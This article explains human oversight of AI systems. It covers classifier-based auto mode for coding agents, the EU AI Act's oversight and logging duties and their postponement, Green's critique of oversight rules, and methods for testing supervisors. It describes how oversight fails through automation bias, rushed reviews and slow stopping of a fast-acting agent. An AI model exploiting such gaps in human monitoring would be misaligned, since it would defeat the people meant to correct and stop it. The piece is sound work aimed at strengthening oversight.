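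Hallsworth also cites a paper's argument that paying someone to supervise an AI costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. The cost of each error caught certainly rises. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors finds one in every 25 items if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and one in every 250 if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. This strengthens the case for automating routine review and reserving human reviewers for decisions where a single error would be very expensive.

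Anthropic's advice is consistent with that division. The company says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. In its documentation, it also suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. The best reason for this advice is that a developer may have information unavailable to the classifier, such as which server the company could not operate without.

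Developers can leave auto mode on and write a rule that forces a prompt for particular tools, such as the one that releases software to customers. The prompts would then be few enough for developers to review each one carefully.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Organisations cannot always choose where to use human oversight. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or act as safety components in medical devices. This requirement would not usually cover a developer's coding agent.

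The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the main duty, which falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

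- understand its capabilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

None of this requires a person to approve every action. A provider could send routine decisions to an automated check and still comply, as long as people could monitor, override and stop the system. The check could not replace those people entirely, because the article requires oversight by "natural persons", the legal term for human beings.

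The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that supervisors be able to stay aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since in the trial described earlier even physicians trained to use AI followed its wrong recommendations.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognise faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. These exceptions cover many of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

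A second person adds less when both people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only 4%. But if half of those errors involve faces so alike that anyone would be fooled, both would confirm about 11%. The word "separately" in the rule matters because a second person who sees the first one's decision may agree with it for that reason alone.

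The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hallsworth's claim that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job is therefore wrong about skills. But neither article limits how many cases a person can review in an hour or how long they can keep reviewing. A court or regulator might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time.

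### When the duties apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

| High-risk systems | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
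| AI in products covered by listed EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems is broad. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A company could therefore put a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 and go on selling it for years, as long as its design did not change significantly.

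The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but they may narrow its scope. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements for some regulated products because other EU laws already provide equal protection. Article 14 is among the requirements it may limit. The amendments also softened a general duty to promote AI literacy, so organisations no longer have to guarantee any particular level of it among their staff, though the separate requirement for competent overseers remains.

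The Act does not specify how well a supervisor must perform. Technical standards could fill that gap, and a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one such standard, which covers quality management rather than oversight.

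### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, has argued that rules like these can do harm. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. A flawed algorithm becomes easier to adopt when people expect a human reviewer to catch its errors. If it then causes harm, its vendor and the agency that bought it can blame the reviewer.

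Suppose a city is considering software that looks for benefit fraud, and a trial shows that it would wrongly flag 300 families a year. The council approves it on condition that a caseworker reviews every flag. If the caseworkers overturn only 20% of the wrong flags, 240 families a year will still face a false accusation. The review requirement spares 60 families, but without it the council might have rejected the software because of its errors.

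Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review that case through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

One reply is that people can oversee some systems well. Human review removed most of the serious errors from machine-transcribed medical notes, for example. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight can be effective if organisations assign it deliberately, train and equip the people who do it, and judge it by how much it reduces harm. They also accept that effective oversight is sometimes impossible, and warn against giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it may seem, and both positions imply that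 an organisation should have evidence before it relies on a supervisor.

Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that high-risk systems must meet separate requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management, and that Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. A provider therefore cannot excuse an inaccurate system just by adding a reviewer, which answers part of Green's objection. The rest remains unanswered because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to measure whether the reviewer catches errors.

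Green's proposal has drawbacks. Requiring public approval of every algorithm would delay good systems as well as bad ones. The proposal also applies to governments, so it would not help with a private company's hiring software or coding agents. Requiring evidence that a supervisor can do the job is easier to extend to companies, which could start collecting it without waiting for a law.

### Testing a supervisor before relying on one

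The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether they can catch errors. Three measurements would give much better evidence that they can.

The deployer can measure how often reviewers miss errors under real load by planting some in their work while keeping the usual pace and interruptions. Some of these errors should appear late in a shift or during the busiest hour. The deployer also needs to count false alarms.

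Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how often a supervisor misses them. To be 95% confident that a supervisor misses fewer than 20% of errors, the deployer needs to see them catch all 14 out of 14, or at least 21 out of 22. Catching four out of five is too little evidence to tell whether a supervisor is excellent or mediocre.

A low miss rate is not enough, because the supervisor may catch only errors that other safeguards would have stopped anyway. To measure what the supervisor adds, the deployer should also count how many planted errors get past the automated checks and how many of those the supervisor catches.

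The deployer first finds out how long people need to review a case well without being rushed, then compares this with the time they have. If a careful check takes four minutes and 40 cases arrive each hour, the job needs three reviewers, however well trained they are. The Ford School (2025), where Green teaches, cites him on this problem, describing overseers with "a tight schedule" and many cases.

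Review times can show that reviewers are not doing a required check. If the check takes four minutes and the median review lasts eight seconds, most items are not getting a real review. A long review time is weaker evidence that the check was done, because the reviewer may have left the screen open while answering the phone.

The most convincing test of a supervisor's authority to stop the system is a drill in which they stop it during a working day without asking permission. The deployer can then see whether the stop works, how long it takes and whether a manager objects to the lost output. The deployer should also check what happened after real stops. If supervisors who halted the system for good reason got into trouble for missing targets, their authority is unlikely to hold when work next gets busy.

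The supervisor also has to be able to stop the agent before it does harm. Suppose an agent sends a message every two seconds, and the supervisor takes 12 seconds to notice a problem, five to decide what to do and three to stop the agent. Ten messages will have gone out by then. That may be tolerable for meeting reminders but not for customers' medical records, which would need approval before sending or an automatic block.

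A supervisor may fail one of these tests through no fault of their own. The deployer can reduce the workload, improve the evidence on the screen or give the supervisor more authority, and then test again. Until the supervisor passes, the deployer should decide how much the AI may do by itself and what other safeguards to use as if there were no human supervision.
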